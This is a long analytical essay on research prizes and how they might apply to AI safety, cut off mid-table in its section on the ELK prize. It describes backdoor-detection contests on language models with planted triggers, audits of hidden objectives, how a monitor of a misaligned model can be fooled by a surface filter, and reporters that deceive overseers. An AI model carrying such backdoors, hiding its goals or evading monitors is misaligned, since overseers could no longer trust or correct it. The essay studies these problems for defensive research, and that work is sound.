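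DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are the best-known case of a prize that helped to build a field. In the first race, in March 2004, fifteen vehicles tried to cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the one that got farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled a little over seven miles. In the second, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford University team that had not entered the first race won the $2 million prize.

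The races attracted universities, car companies, hobbyists and even a high school. One entrant, the founder of the loudspeaker manufacturer Velodyne, developed a laser sensor for his own vehicle and then sold it to other teams. DARPA held a third contest in 2007, in a mock town with traffic. When Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, it hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams.

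It is harder to say how much of this DARPA caused. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, partly with DARPA's money, and better sensors and cheaper computers would have helped the field in any case. Rethink Priorities reports that Sigurdson (2021) used a sample of more than 1,600 scientists to compare those who took part in the 2005 race with similar scientists who did not. Over the next ten years, the participants gained 31 per cent more co-authors per year than the comparison group and were more likely to write with people from other disciplines.

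Sigurdson compared changes over time, so the result does not simply reflect participants having always been more sociable. But people who were about to widen their interests may have been more likely to enter. Rethink Priorities adds that it is unclear to what extent having more co-authors leads to more or better innovation.

The races were easy for newcomers to join. A team could start with an ordinary car and add sensors and computers. DARPA provided the course, and anyone could see how far each vehicle had gone. When the teams failed in 2004, each lost one vehicle's run and could try again nineteen months later. By 2007 DARPA was also paying eleven of the teams up to $1 million each in advance, so it did not rely on the prize alone for the later results.

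### The Google Lunar X Prize

In 2007 the X Prize Foundation, which had run the Ansari prize, announced a much more ambitious contest with $30 million from Google. The first prize of $20 million would go to a mostly privately funded team that landed a craft on the Moon, moved it 500 metres and sent back video. About thirty teams registered. The foundation extended the deadline several times, from 2012 to the end of March 2018. In January 2018 it announced that no team could launch in time, and the main prizes went unclaimed.

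For a dissertation that Rethink Priorities summarises, Kay (2011) studied the contest in its early years through interviews, questionnaires, documents and direct observation. He found that it attracted people and organisations from outside the space industry, as well as volunteers and partners who never formally entered. Most participants cared more about visibility, prestige and the chance to work on space technology than about the money. But he warned that raising funds could distract them from engineering, and that prizes might need to come with seed money or promises to buy the technology.

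Later events supported his warning. Teams had to pay for a rocket launch before they could attempt the task, and a single mission could cost several times the first prize. In 2015 the foundation tried to help by paying five teams $5.25 million for reaching technical milestones, but this was far less than they needed. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit and one of the five finalists, continued after the contest ended and spent about $100 million. Its craft crashed on the Moon in April 2019.

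Whether the contest failed depends on what it was for. The foundation said that teams had raised more than $300 million, and several continued as companies. Murray and colleagues (2012) would count this in the contest's favour. They studied the foundation's Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of petrol. Using observation, interviews and surveys, they found that its organisers wanted to educate the public and give new technologies credibility, as well as to obtain cars. They concluded that having a winner is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prize to succeed.

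Counting publicity or new companies as success is reasonable, but it makes it easy to excuse any result. A sponsor that plans to count them should say so at the start and decide how to measure them. Neither X Prize study had a comparison group, so neither can show what the teams would have done without the prize.

The automotive contest also had trouble with its rules. Miles per gallon suits petrol engines but is awkward for electric or hydrogen cars, and a poor conversion would have favoured some technologies over others. Murray and colleagues found that organisers could not foresee every such problem and had to change rules during the contest, after teams had spent money based on the old ones. To win DARPA's desert races, by contrast, a vehicle only had to finish the course fastest.

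### Money and prestige

Rethink Priorities concludes that very large cash prizes are probably not worth it and that sponsors should focus on making prizes prestigious and visible. The six studies it reviewed disagree, but overall they suggest only a weak link between the size of a cash prize and the amount of innovation.

The agricultural prizes are the main support for this view. On average, the money covered only about a third of the inventor's selling price for one machine. Brunt and colleagues found that doubling the number of cash prizes, with their average value unchanged, raised the number of entrants by 23 per cent, but raising the average value without adding prizes did not attract more. Doubling the number of prizes may also have doubled the number of classes to enter, so part of this increase may not reflect greater appeal.

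A medal could also help the winner sell machines, because farmers trusted the society's tests. The society protected that trust by refusing to reward poor work. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves, tested the entries in a field and found none good enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, one of the losers, won it the next year with an improved machine.

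Maintaining this reputation was expensive. An 1878 estimate put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year, while over the whole period the society paid less than £150 in prize money per show. Rethink Priorities quotes a similar modern estimate from Jim English, whom McKinsey interviewed. English thought a sponsor might expect to run a $50,000 prize for $60,000 or $75,000 a year, when the real cost, including publicity and administration, could be $500,000 or more. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that sponsors who replace cash with prestige may not save much.

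Programmers on TopCoder also care about more than cash. Its executives told Boudreau and colleagues that people performed about equally well with or without a cash prize, and only about a third of the contests offered one. But these contests took just over an hour and gave each programmer a public rating, which companies such as Google and Microsoft used in hiring. A better rating may not be enough to persuade people to give up a year's salary.

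There is also evidence that money matters. Rethink Priorities reports that in another software contest, with more than 500 developers, cash produced more than non-monetary rewards alone. Kay, whom the review cites in favour of prestige, also concluded that larger prizes had larger effects on innovation. The participants he studied were not mainly after the money, but a large sum helped publicise the contest. A little-known sponsor may therefore need to offer a larger prize than a famous one to get noticed.

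Sponsors can also offer things that entrants need and can't easily buy. Crawford and Wulkan describe a US Air Force contest to improve specialised computer chips. Instead of a cash prize, the contest gave selected participants access to design tools worth millions of dollars.

How a sponsor divides the prize money also affects the novelty of entries and the effort people make in later contests. In a field experiment described by Rethink Priorities, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) studied a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prizes. Giving everything to one winner produced more novel software than dividing the money among several people. Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) found the same within a single contest, using an online experiment and data on 260 contests from an innovation platform. But they also found that people who had won nothing in a winner-takes-all contest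 made less effort in the next one. A single prize therefore suits a sponsor that wants one unusual idea, while a sponsor that hopes to build a community over several years has reason to reward more people.

Recognition prizes may be better at bringing researchers into a topic. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) used 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007 to compare scientific topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics without prizewinners. In the five to ten years after a prize, the topics with prizewinners had 40 per cent more publications and 37 per cent more new researchers. Rethink Priorities considers this stronger evidence than anything it found for inducement prizes. But prize committees may be good at recognising topics that are about to grow, and matching topics on their past cannot fully correct for this. Some of the new researchers must also have come from other topics,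 which may have been equally important.

### Grants that tolerate failure

Prizes are often said to encourage bold ideas because the sponsor does not have to approve a plan. But some grants also let researchers change direction, and they pay even if the first attempts fail. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two kinds of grant in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists for five years at a time, lets them choose their projects and is lenient at the first review. The US National Institutes of Health usually fund a specific project for a shorter period and expect results before renewing the grant.

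The economists compared Hughes investigators with scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health who had similar early careers, including prestigious awards for young researchers. After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1 per cent as expected from the comparison group. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This is what one would expect of people taking more risks.

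The extra citations might have come from the prestige of the appointment rather than from better work. Another study that Rethink Priorities describes, by Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), makes this less likely. It found that becoming a Hughes investigator increased citations to a scientist's articles only slightly and briefly. A more serious problem is that the Hughes Institute also gave its investigators more money and chose them for their promise, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference.

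The study compares two kinds of grant, so it does not show that grants are better than prizes. But it weakens the argument that researchers need the pressure of a contest to do original work. A prize leaves less room for failure than even a short grant, so researchers who depend on winning may prefer a safe method that they can finish before the deadline. The study supports long grants for exploratory research by people a funder already knows to be good. It does not help funders find talented people they have never heard of, which InnoCentive did well.

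### What carries over to AI safety

Most of this evidence comes from engineering and software, where entrants knew the goal and judges could test whether they had met it. For some AI safety problems, organizers can also give outsiders a clear task and score the results, such as finding flaws in a model or building a detector for a particular attack. The findings from TopCoder and InnoCentive are most relevant to these contests, especially when a contest is easy to enter and specialists have run out of ideas.

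The InnoCentive example is less relevant when researchers still disagree about what the problem is. InnoCentive's outsiders could suggest how to make a compound without learning why the company wanted it. Someone who wants to show that an AI system will behave well in untested situations must first understand what would count as showing it. That may take months of study, and a newcomer who is paid only for winning has little reason to start.

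Prestige may also work differently in AI safety. Winners of the agricultural prizes could sell more machines, and the DARPA teams had skills that car and technology companies soon wanted. A good safety result often has no buyer, so its author benefits mainly by getting a job or a grant. A prize could help with that if AI companies and safety funders respect the body awarding it, but they would care little about a medal from a new sponsor.

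Redirected effort is a greater concern in a small field, where many entrants may already work on AI safety. A sponsor can partly check for this by asking entrants at registration what they would otherwise be doing, and by contacting losers as well as winners a year later. People may not answer accurately, but most sponsors lack even rough answers.

A sponsor with several problems of similar importance could copy the agricultural society's rotation, drawing lots to decide which problem gets a prize each year and then comparing the amount and quality of work on each. Drawing lots would prevent the sponsor from choosing topics that were about to grow anyway. The sponsor should announce only the current year's problem, so that researchers cannot delay work on a problem until its prize year.

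## Problems that can be specified and checked

A prize challenge suits a problem only if a stranger who has read the rules can tell whether an entry qualifies, and a qualifying entry would make progress on the safety problem the sponsor cares about. Teams cannot judge whether an attempt is worth months of work if the rules are unclear. The sponsor can also pay the full prize and gain nothing if winning has little to do with safety.

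A clear rule can still reward useless work. In 2022 researchers from New York University, the safety research organisation FAR AI and elsewhere ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that language models do worse as they get larger. In *Inverse Scaling*, their paper on the contest, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out that anyone could make such a task by taking simple true-or-false questions and swapping the answers. Larger models would score worse because they know more of the right answers, and anyone could confirm this from the results, but the task would show only that the answer key was wrong.

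Other rules set the right goal, but nobody can check whether an entry meets it. A sponsor could offer $1 million for an AI system that never deceives its users, but no test covers every situation the system might meet. The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution in enough detail for a technical prize. Prizes for such work usually need a panel of experts to judge entries.

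Many problems fall between those that are easy to check and those that are hard to check. In BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, entrants study a small model that detects eight features of a text, such as whether it mentions food. They must say which feature the model represents in an unusual way and explain how it does so. Anyone who knows the answer can check the feature an entrant names, but a random guess has a one-in-eight chance of being right. The explanation is much harder to guess, but also much harder to mark.

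### Prizes for tests that expose a weakness

An entry to the Inverse Scaling Prize consisted of at least 300 questions with correct answers, results for several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, and an argument for why the failure mattered. The organisers offered $250,000, divided into ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Teams that entered the first round received reviewers' comments and could submit an improved version in the second. The organisers received 99 submissions over the two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prizes.

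The winning tasks are easy for people. One inserts "not" into common-sense questions, so a model has to say whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models guessed roughly at random, while many of the larger ones did worse than chance, apparently because they ignored the "not". This could matter if someone told an AI system to avoid a side effect and the system took the instruction as a request to cause it.

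Entrants had chosen their questions using GPT-3, so they might have found quirks of that model rather than a general weakness. To guard against this, the organisers also ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They paid contractors to answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task, and the contractors agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

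The organisers withheld the larger prizes because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. The third prizes, at $5,000 each, came to $55,000, less than a quarter of the purse. A falling score is easy to verify, but most of the money depended on a judgment about whether the fall mattered.

Some of the weaknesses also lessened as models improved. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with more computing power than any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks and rose steadily on one. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the tasks where scores rose again, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the smallest. They also obtained results for OpenAI's GPT-4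 on five tasks. It had improved on three, gave mixed results on one, and did poorly on one that requires an unexpected ending to a famous quotation.

The contest's results soon became outdated as a list of lasting flaws in language models. They were more useful as a warning about forecasting, because they showed that the direction of a trend in small models can reverse in larger ones. That is a contribution to safety research, although it is not what entrants were supposed to find.

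SafeBench also awarded prizes for benchmarks, but judges chose the winners. Some of the entries may make later work easier to check. For example, Anthropic has since reported scores on Cybench, one of the winning benchmarks, when releasing new models.

### Prizes for finding a planted flaw

A sponsor can make a problem checkable by planting the answer. For example, it can train a backdoor, or trojan, into a model. This is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so the model can pass ordinary safety tests and misbehave later. Because the sponsor knows the trigger, it can mark entries quickly.

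Researchers ran two Trojan Detection Challenges at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. One task in 2022 was to tell networks with trojans from clean ones. In 2023, entrants had to find triggers in a language model. The organisers scored them separately for recovering the planted triggers and for finding any text that produced the planted output. Many strings can make a model produce a given output, so an entrant who finds one has not necessarily found the planted trigger.

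MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a page by organisers at the university's computer science laboratory, describes a smaller, less ambitious contest to find four secret trojans in an image model. The prize for each trojan was $1,000, split among everyone who identified it, plus a share of the authorship of the final report. Of the five entries that found any trojans, two found all four, two found three, and one found one. The organisers spent at most $4,000 in prize money and got a comparison of five methods on the same problem.

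In February 2026 the trading company Jane Street launched a much harder contest, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel advertised on his show. Delaney puts the prize money at $50,000. The company had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and into a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could download the models, or send prompts to the large ones through an online service that also showed some of their internal activity.

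Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody solved the other two. The warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. The first large model responded to a grid of dots and Os with the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules.

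Kruger, one of the entrants, had announced in March that he had solved everything, but he was wrong about every model. For each large model, he had found a phrase that made it write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Another participant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge. Kruger later concluded that his phrases had only led the models to role-play. His analysis of the first model had even turned up many dots and Os, which he discarded as noise.

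More cautious entrants had the same trouble. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard describes repeating each experiment and changing one detail at a time. The first model wrote insecure login code when given the instruction "Current year: 2025." but not when the year was changed to 2026. This effect was repeatable, but it was not the backdoor. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon writes that the organisers were "intentionally vague" and that his team had no principled way to tell a real backdoor from a quirk of the model. Three separate methods led the team to the same candidate for the third model's backdoor, but Jane Street reported that nobody had fully identified it.

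The company could check any claim against its own records, but entrants knew only that a trigger would cause "dramatically different behavior". An outsider given the rules and an entry could not have told whether the entry qualified. There is a case for this design, since someone inspecting a real model would not know what to look for either. But entrants can spend weeks, and rent expensive computers, without ever learning that they are on the wrong track.

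Jane Street reported that even the planted warm-up trigger was broader than intended and often worked on general mentions of pi. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist who found the first large model's behaviour describes losing time on the warm-up because so many different prompts set it off.

A sponsor can avoid some of these problems. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes an earlier puzzle that gave solvers a complete network and asked what it did, so they could test their ideas by running it. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* announces another company's contest, for which the company released seven small models, one of which contained an undisclosed trigger sentence. Before the launch, it also published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, which lets it prove later what the answer was but prevents it from changing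 that answer. The company says that the correct sentence visibly sets off the backdoor behaviour, so winners can check the answer themselves. These are promotional claims, but the design is sound if they are true.

The safety benefit of a win is less certain. The astrophysicist solved the first large model on the last day by comparing its parameters with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, and other successful entrants also used such comparisons. A developer that suspects someone has tampered with its model can do the same, but an outsider who has only the finished model may have nothing to compare it with. A backdoor that a sponsor adds through brief extra training may also leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

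Planted flaws are also useful in ordinary research, without a prize. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate the model. Three of the teams found the goal. A grant could pay for more research of this kind.

### How a score can rise without any gain in safety

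Delaney suggests a prize for monitors, which are AI systems that watch another AI system and flag harmful actions. Entrants would have to use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger, deliberately misaligned model with some minimum reliability, on a limited computing budget. Anyone could check the score, but a high score would not always mean a good monitor.

Suppose the test contains 100 harmful computer programs and 900 harmless ones, all written by AI, and the prize goes to any monitor that catches at least 90 per cent of the harmful programs. A monitor that flags everything would win, so the sponsor adds a rule that a monitor may flag at most 5 per cent of the harmless programs. But suppose the model that wrote the harmful programs tended to make them long. The table compares three monitors, with invented figures.

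| Monitor | Harmful programs caught in the test | Harmless programs flagged | Harmful programs caught if all are short | Wins the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Flags any program over 40 lines | 92% | 4% | 0% | Yes |
| Examines what the program does | 87% | 3% | 86% | No |

The sponsor would pay for a filter that any attacker could evade by writing shorter programs, and reject the only monitor worth using. This could happen without cheating, because a team that trains its monitor on the sponsor's published examples may never notice that the monitor has learned to measure length.

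### What it costs to protect the score

Organisers usually keep the test secret until entries close, because models may have seen a public test during training and remember the answers. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski wanted to know how AI systems would rank on SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, if the test were not public (*Konwinski Prize*, 2024). He offered $1 million to the first open-source system to score above 90 per cent on a new version of the benchmark.

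His solution was to collect the test problems only after the deadline, so that nobody could have seen them, but this made the contest slower. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that 616 teams entered the first round, which closed in March 2025. They had to wait until June for the first prizes, and nobody could submit anything in the meantime.

Secrecy, however, would not have helped with the monitors. If the sponsor had made the secret programs in the same way as the published ones, the harmful programs would still have been long, and the length filter would have won again. The secret test has to come from a different source. The Inverse Scaling Prize did this by having two leading AI companies run its tests on private models, but most sponsors cannot arrange that, and entrants cannot repeat the results on models they cannot access.

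The sponsor also has to replace a secret test once entrants have seen it or have received enough scores to work out how to score well. First Proof, a mathematics project that posted its first problems in February 2026, used ten results that leading mathematicians had proved but not published. That kept the answers off the internet, but the organisers could use each problem only once and needed willing experts with unpublished work.

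Sponsors can also score several things, such as false alarms, speed, and results on programs from different models. Each extra requirement rules out a shortcut but can also eliminate good entries. If a strong monitor has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59 per cent chance of passing them all. Combining the results into a single score avoids this, but the sponsor must then decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, and entrants will work on whichever part of the score is easiest to raise.

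The third remedy is to have people review the entries. The Inverse Scaling contractors checked 50 questions for each winning task, at least 550 in total. This work needed no special knowledge, and they could catch a wrong answer key but couldn't judge whether a weakness mattered. An expert on monitors would spot the length filter by reading its code. If that takes two hours per entry, 100 entries would take 200 hours, though the sponsor can avoid most of this work by having the expert read only the entries that pass the test.

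Review also weakens the guarantee that made the contest attractive. If reviewers can refuse a qualifying entry because it goes against the spirit of the contest, an outsider can no longer tell from the rules who should win. The sponsor can reduce this uncertainty by listing the grounds for refusal in advance. MIT CSAIL's rules, for example, reject entries that the organisers cannot reproduce from the code or that were made entirely with someone else's off-the-shelf code.

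### Promising to buy the product

An advance market commitment also depends on a specification that outsiders can check. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The vaccines had to meet standards for safety and effectiveness in poor countries, and regulators already had ways to test both.

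Donors topped up the price of the early doses. The price for poor countries later fell to $2 or $3 a dose, compared with $50 to $100 in rich countries. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and the programme had immunised more than 150 million children.

These figures do not show how much the commitment added. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and two companies were close to finishing better versions when the programme began. The money probably did more to get factories built and doses delivered than to spur invention. That was extremely valuable, but it is weak evidence that a similar promise would produce a technology that does not yet exist.

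Frontier, a fund that the payments company Stripe launched with partners in 2022, deals with a less mature technology. It has committed to buy $925 million of permanent carbon removal by 2030. Because nobody knows which method will work best, it pays for carbon dioxide removed from the air and does not require a particular machine. The sum is fixed, so the quantity removed depends on the price. Frontier could buy 1.85 million tonnes of removal at $500 a tonne, or 9.25 million at $100. Checking is harder than with vaccines, since some methods spread crushed rock on fields and the buyer has to estimate how much carbon the rock has absorbed.

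Several proposals from 2026 would apply the idea to AI hardware. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for refitting data centres so that their chips can run existing AI models but cannot train new ones. Governments could use such equipment to check that others are keeping an agreement to limit training. Delaney suggests a commitment to buy a set number of the devices, or a prize for a prototype that meets targets for cost and quality. He thinks this kind of verification is probably the most promising area for AI safety prizes, because people know what they want and can describe it in technical detail. Others have proposed that donors add to what AI companies pay for secure computing clusters.

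The form of the promise matters more here than it did for vaccines. Suppose a device costs $20 million to develop and $2,000 to make, and the sponsor promises to buy 10,000 of them at $5,000 each. A company that meets the specification earns $30 million above its manufacturing costs, or $10 million after development costs. Suppose instead that data centres must pay $1,000 per device and the sponsor adds $4,000. If data centres buy only 4,000 devices, the company earns $12 million above its manufacturing costs and loses $8 million overall.

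Health ministries wanted vaccines, so a subsidy was enough to produce sales. A data centre operator has no reason to want a device that restricts its own chips unless a law or treaty requires it. Until then, a sponsor would have to promise to buy the devices outright, and could be left with a large unused stock.

The specification is also harder to write. Engineers can measure a device's price and how much it slows the chips down, but they also need to know whether it will withstand an owner who keeps it on site, badly wants to defeat it, and may have a government's resources. A laboratory test covers only the attacks the testers have thought of. A sponsor could hold back part of the payment for a year while others try to break the device, which brings the problem closer to a contest between attackers and defenders. Developers would want a higher price for taking that risk.

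### When AI agents enter

A clear score also lets AI agents make many attempts at a problem, because they can check each result and try again. Several of Jane Street's entrants worked this way. zxsimon's team had an agent send the models test prompts and report anything suspicious. The astrophysicist gave Google's Gemini a list of fragments from the first large model. After a few rounds, Gemini suggested the pattern that led to the Game of Life, while Claude and ChatGPT missed it.

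AI help did not make the answers reliable. Kruger worked with Claude throughout, had five AI models debate each major decision, and recorded more than 5,000 experiments, but still got everything wrong. Entrants in this contest could not check their own answers, so AI could also help them produce false leads faster.

AI systems have done better in mathematics. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, they solved at least six of First Proof's ten unpublished problems when the organisers gave AI companies and the public a week to work on them. The project had no money and no formal grading in that round. Proofs in ordinary mathematical language still need an expert reader, so many plausible attempts can cost a sponsor far more to read than they cost to produce.

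Making many attempts also increases the role of luck. A monitor that catches 85 per cent of harmful programs on average has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the 90 per cent mark by luck on a test with 100 of them. If an agent produces 20 such monitors whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 88 per cent. Requiring each monitor to pass a second test with new programs reduces this to about 18 per cent. Using 1,000 harmful programs in the first test would nearly eliminate lucky passes, but the sponsor would have to create ten times as many programs for it.

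A sponsor may not need a contest if agents can do the work. Suppose an attempt by an agent costs $200 and has a 1 per cent chance of solving the problem. A solution then costs $20,000 on average, so a sponsor with a $50,000 purse would do better to run the agents itself. The contest is worth the extra money only if entrants know better methods, or if the sponsor is wrong about what agents can do. Some supporters of prizes reply that agents are best at problems where the score rises gradually and worst at those where the goal is clear but nobody knows how to reach it. Jane Street's two unsolved models are of the second kind, although the contest was in spring 2026 and newer systems might do better.

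A sponsor may also pay for progress that was about to happen anyway. If a general-purpose model comes out halfway through a contest and meets the target with little help, the prize goes to whoever runs it first. A year is now a long time to keep a target fixed, since models can go from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it within months. The sponsor could instead require entries to beat the best publicly available model on the closing date by a set margin. This makes planning harder for entrants, but the sponsor pays for what they have added.

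That addition may be small. In the ARC Prize (2026) contest, which tests general problem-solving rather than safety, the entries are AI agents that play unfamiliar games. One of the winning teams at the first milestone found that its hand-built tools made its agent worse, and that letting the model improvise worked better.

Contest rules have begun to address AI-written entries, in different ways. The Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that searches for formulas for mathematical constants, invited AI to its challenge in July 2026. The organisers mixed unproved formulas with others whose proofs they kept encrypted until later, so they could check some answers against existing proofs. A contest for invented scientific discoveries lets people work with an AI system but allows them only one submission per prompt, written with a single language model, which they must name.

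Such limits are hard to enforce. One person can enter under several names, and a sponsor cannot reliably tell how much of an entry an AI system wrote. If a computer can mark the entries, the sponsor may not care much who or what wrote them, because it can accept any number of entries and guard against luck with a larger test. A sponsor that uses a contest to find people to hire or fund has more reason to care. Jane Street said that anyone who could solve its earlier network puzzle had a decent chance of fitting in at the company, but that conclusion is less safe if an agent did most of the solving.

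## Problems that only a panel can judge

Much alignment research produces arguments, definitions and plans, which no program can score. For example, a researcher might define harmful side effects so that developers can train AI systems to avoid them. Others can check that the definition is consistent and try it on simple cases, but this doesn't show that it would work for a system far more capable than any they can test.

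Judges have to look for flaws themselves. Checking a mathematical proof usually takes less skill than finding it, but judging an alignment plan can take as much insight as devising it, because someone may have to imagine the situation in which the plan would fail. If the judges find no such situation, either the plan is sound or they have missed something. A sponsor therefore needs judges skilled enough to compete in the contest, and few people are.

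### The AI Alignment Prize

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about how to align AI systems that are smarter than people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded the prize and had the final say on who won. The organisers accepted technical, philosophical and strategic work of any length, and warned that they would judge it "subjectively". They ran four rounds.

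| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Less than $375 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a wiki page by NunoSempere, gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The organisers' original announcements confirm the figure for each round, so $60,000 is correct.

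Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *Announcement* (2018) that the contest's first round had exceeded their hopes in both quantity and quality, and they tripled the prize money. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won first prize for classifying the ways a measure can stop tracking what it is supposed to measure once someone tries to maximise it. The judges also gave $2,000 to an entry whose main proposal they did not like, because they found the ideas around it intriguing.

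The second round started an argument about additionality. Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the results gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a detailed paper on possible sources of misalignment. A reader asked why a contest meant to stimulate new work should reward a 67-page paper that was already in progress. A commenter, evidently Christiano, replied that he wanted good alignment work to be a reliable source of income. He added that if the prize went only to work it had caused, every winner would have to make it look as though the contest had made a difference.

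Some winners said that the prize had made a difference. Garrabrant's classification had been about a fifth written for months, and he said he probably would not have finished it without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with an account of her research agenda, thought she would otherwise have written it much later or not at all. These are recollections the winners gave to the people who had paid them, but they are specific. They suggest that the prize mostly persuaded people to write up ideas they already had, which is a smaller effect than causing new research but may still be worth a few thousand dollars.

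The number of entries then fell sharply. The fall may be smaller than the table suggests, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev counted participants in the third round and then allowed each participant only one entry in the fourth. They also gave people more than five months for the last round, in case the earlier deadlines had been too short, but received only ten entries. They ended the contest in their *Announcement* of the final results.

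A reader objected that the decline should have corrected itself, since fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning. The standard contest model supports this, and the amount paid per entry rose more than fivefold. But that average is a poor guide to a newcomer's chances, because Garrabrant, Kosoy and Alexander Turner, a student who worked on alignment in his spare time, won or shared eight of the 17 prizes. One participant suggested that about thirty people had tried once and given up because the winning entries looked so polished. Another had stopped paying attention after concluding that the prizes mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway.

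Slepnev, who had proposed ending the contest, thought the prize offered too little money and prestige. He argued that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that a contest with fewer entries loses prestige, so even fewer people enter the next one. He expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He also said it was no fun to work on a project that did not grow. Another commenter still considered the prize a good use of money and thought its main drawback was the time it took. NunoSempere also lists the demands on the organisers' time and the lack of prestige as bottlenecks.

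By the end of the discussion, Slepnev had concluded that a prize for the best work was the wrong way to bring in beginners, because they need small, gradual rewards. He thought a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might suit them better. Others thought he had ended the prize too early. A researcher who needs six months to develop an idea will begin only if she trusts that the prize will still exist when she finishes, so one reader wanted organisers to promise from the start to run a prize for some time.

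The organisation ALTER later ran a narrower contest, offering $50,000 and a possible research job for the best substantial contribution to the research agenda that Kosoy had described in her winning essay. Entrants had until October 2023. People who work on a single agenda can judge entries to it more consistently than they could compare a philosophical essay with a theorem. But the contest was open only to people willing to learn that agenda, and it could not show whether the agenda itself was any good.

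### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran a larger contest in early 2022. The contest was about one problem, which ARC introduces with a story about a diamond in a vault.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and part of the system, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so that people watching the video think the diamond is safe. The predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone, because it had to model the theft to forecast the image. Latent knowledge is information that a model has but does not show in its output, and the problem is how to extract it.

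Developers could train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But they can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator reports the information in the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example, in which someone asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. A model that gives whatever answer people are most likely to believe would answer yes.

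A solution would be a training method that produces the direct translator. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the search for one as a game between a "builder", who proposes a method, and a "breaker", who tries to describe a possible world in which it fails. ARC used this game to judge the contest. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win if it survived every counterexample already on a public list, so that the breaker would have to think of a new one.

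The list served partly as a test, because entrants could check their ideas against it before submitting them. They could also email an outline to ask whether they were on the right track. ARC could add a counterexample during the contest, which later entries then had to handle, so entrants had a reason to submit early. In the AI Alignment Prize, by contrast, a participant had complained that people gained by waiting, because they could build on ideas that others had already posted.

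The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, many of them similar. The table, taken from ARC's *ELK prize results*, lists four kinds and ARC's objections to them.

| Proposed method | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Only an honest reporter tells apart two scenes that look the same on camera | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of random guesses | Honourable mention |
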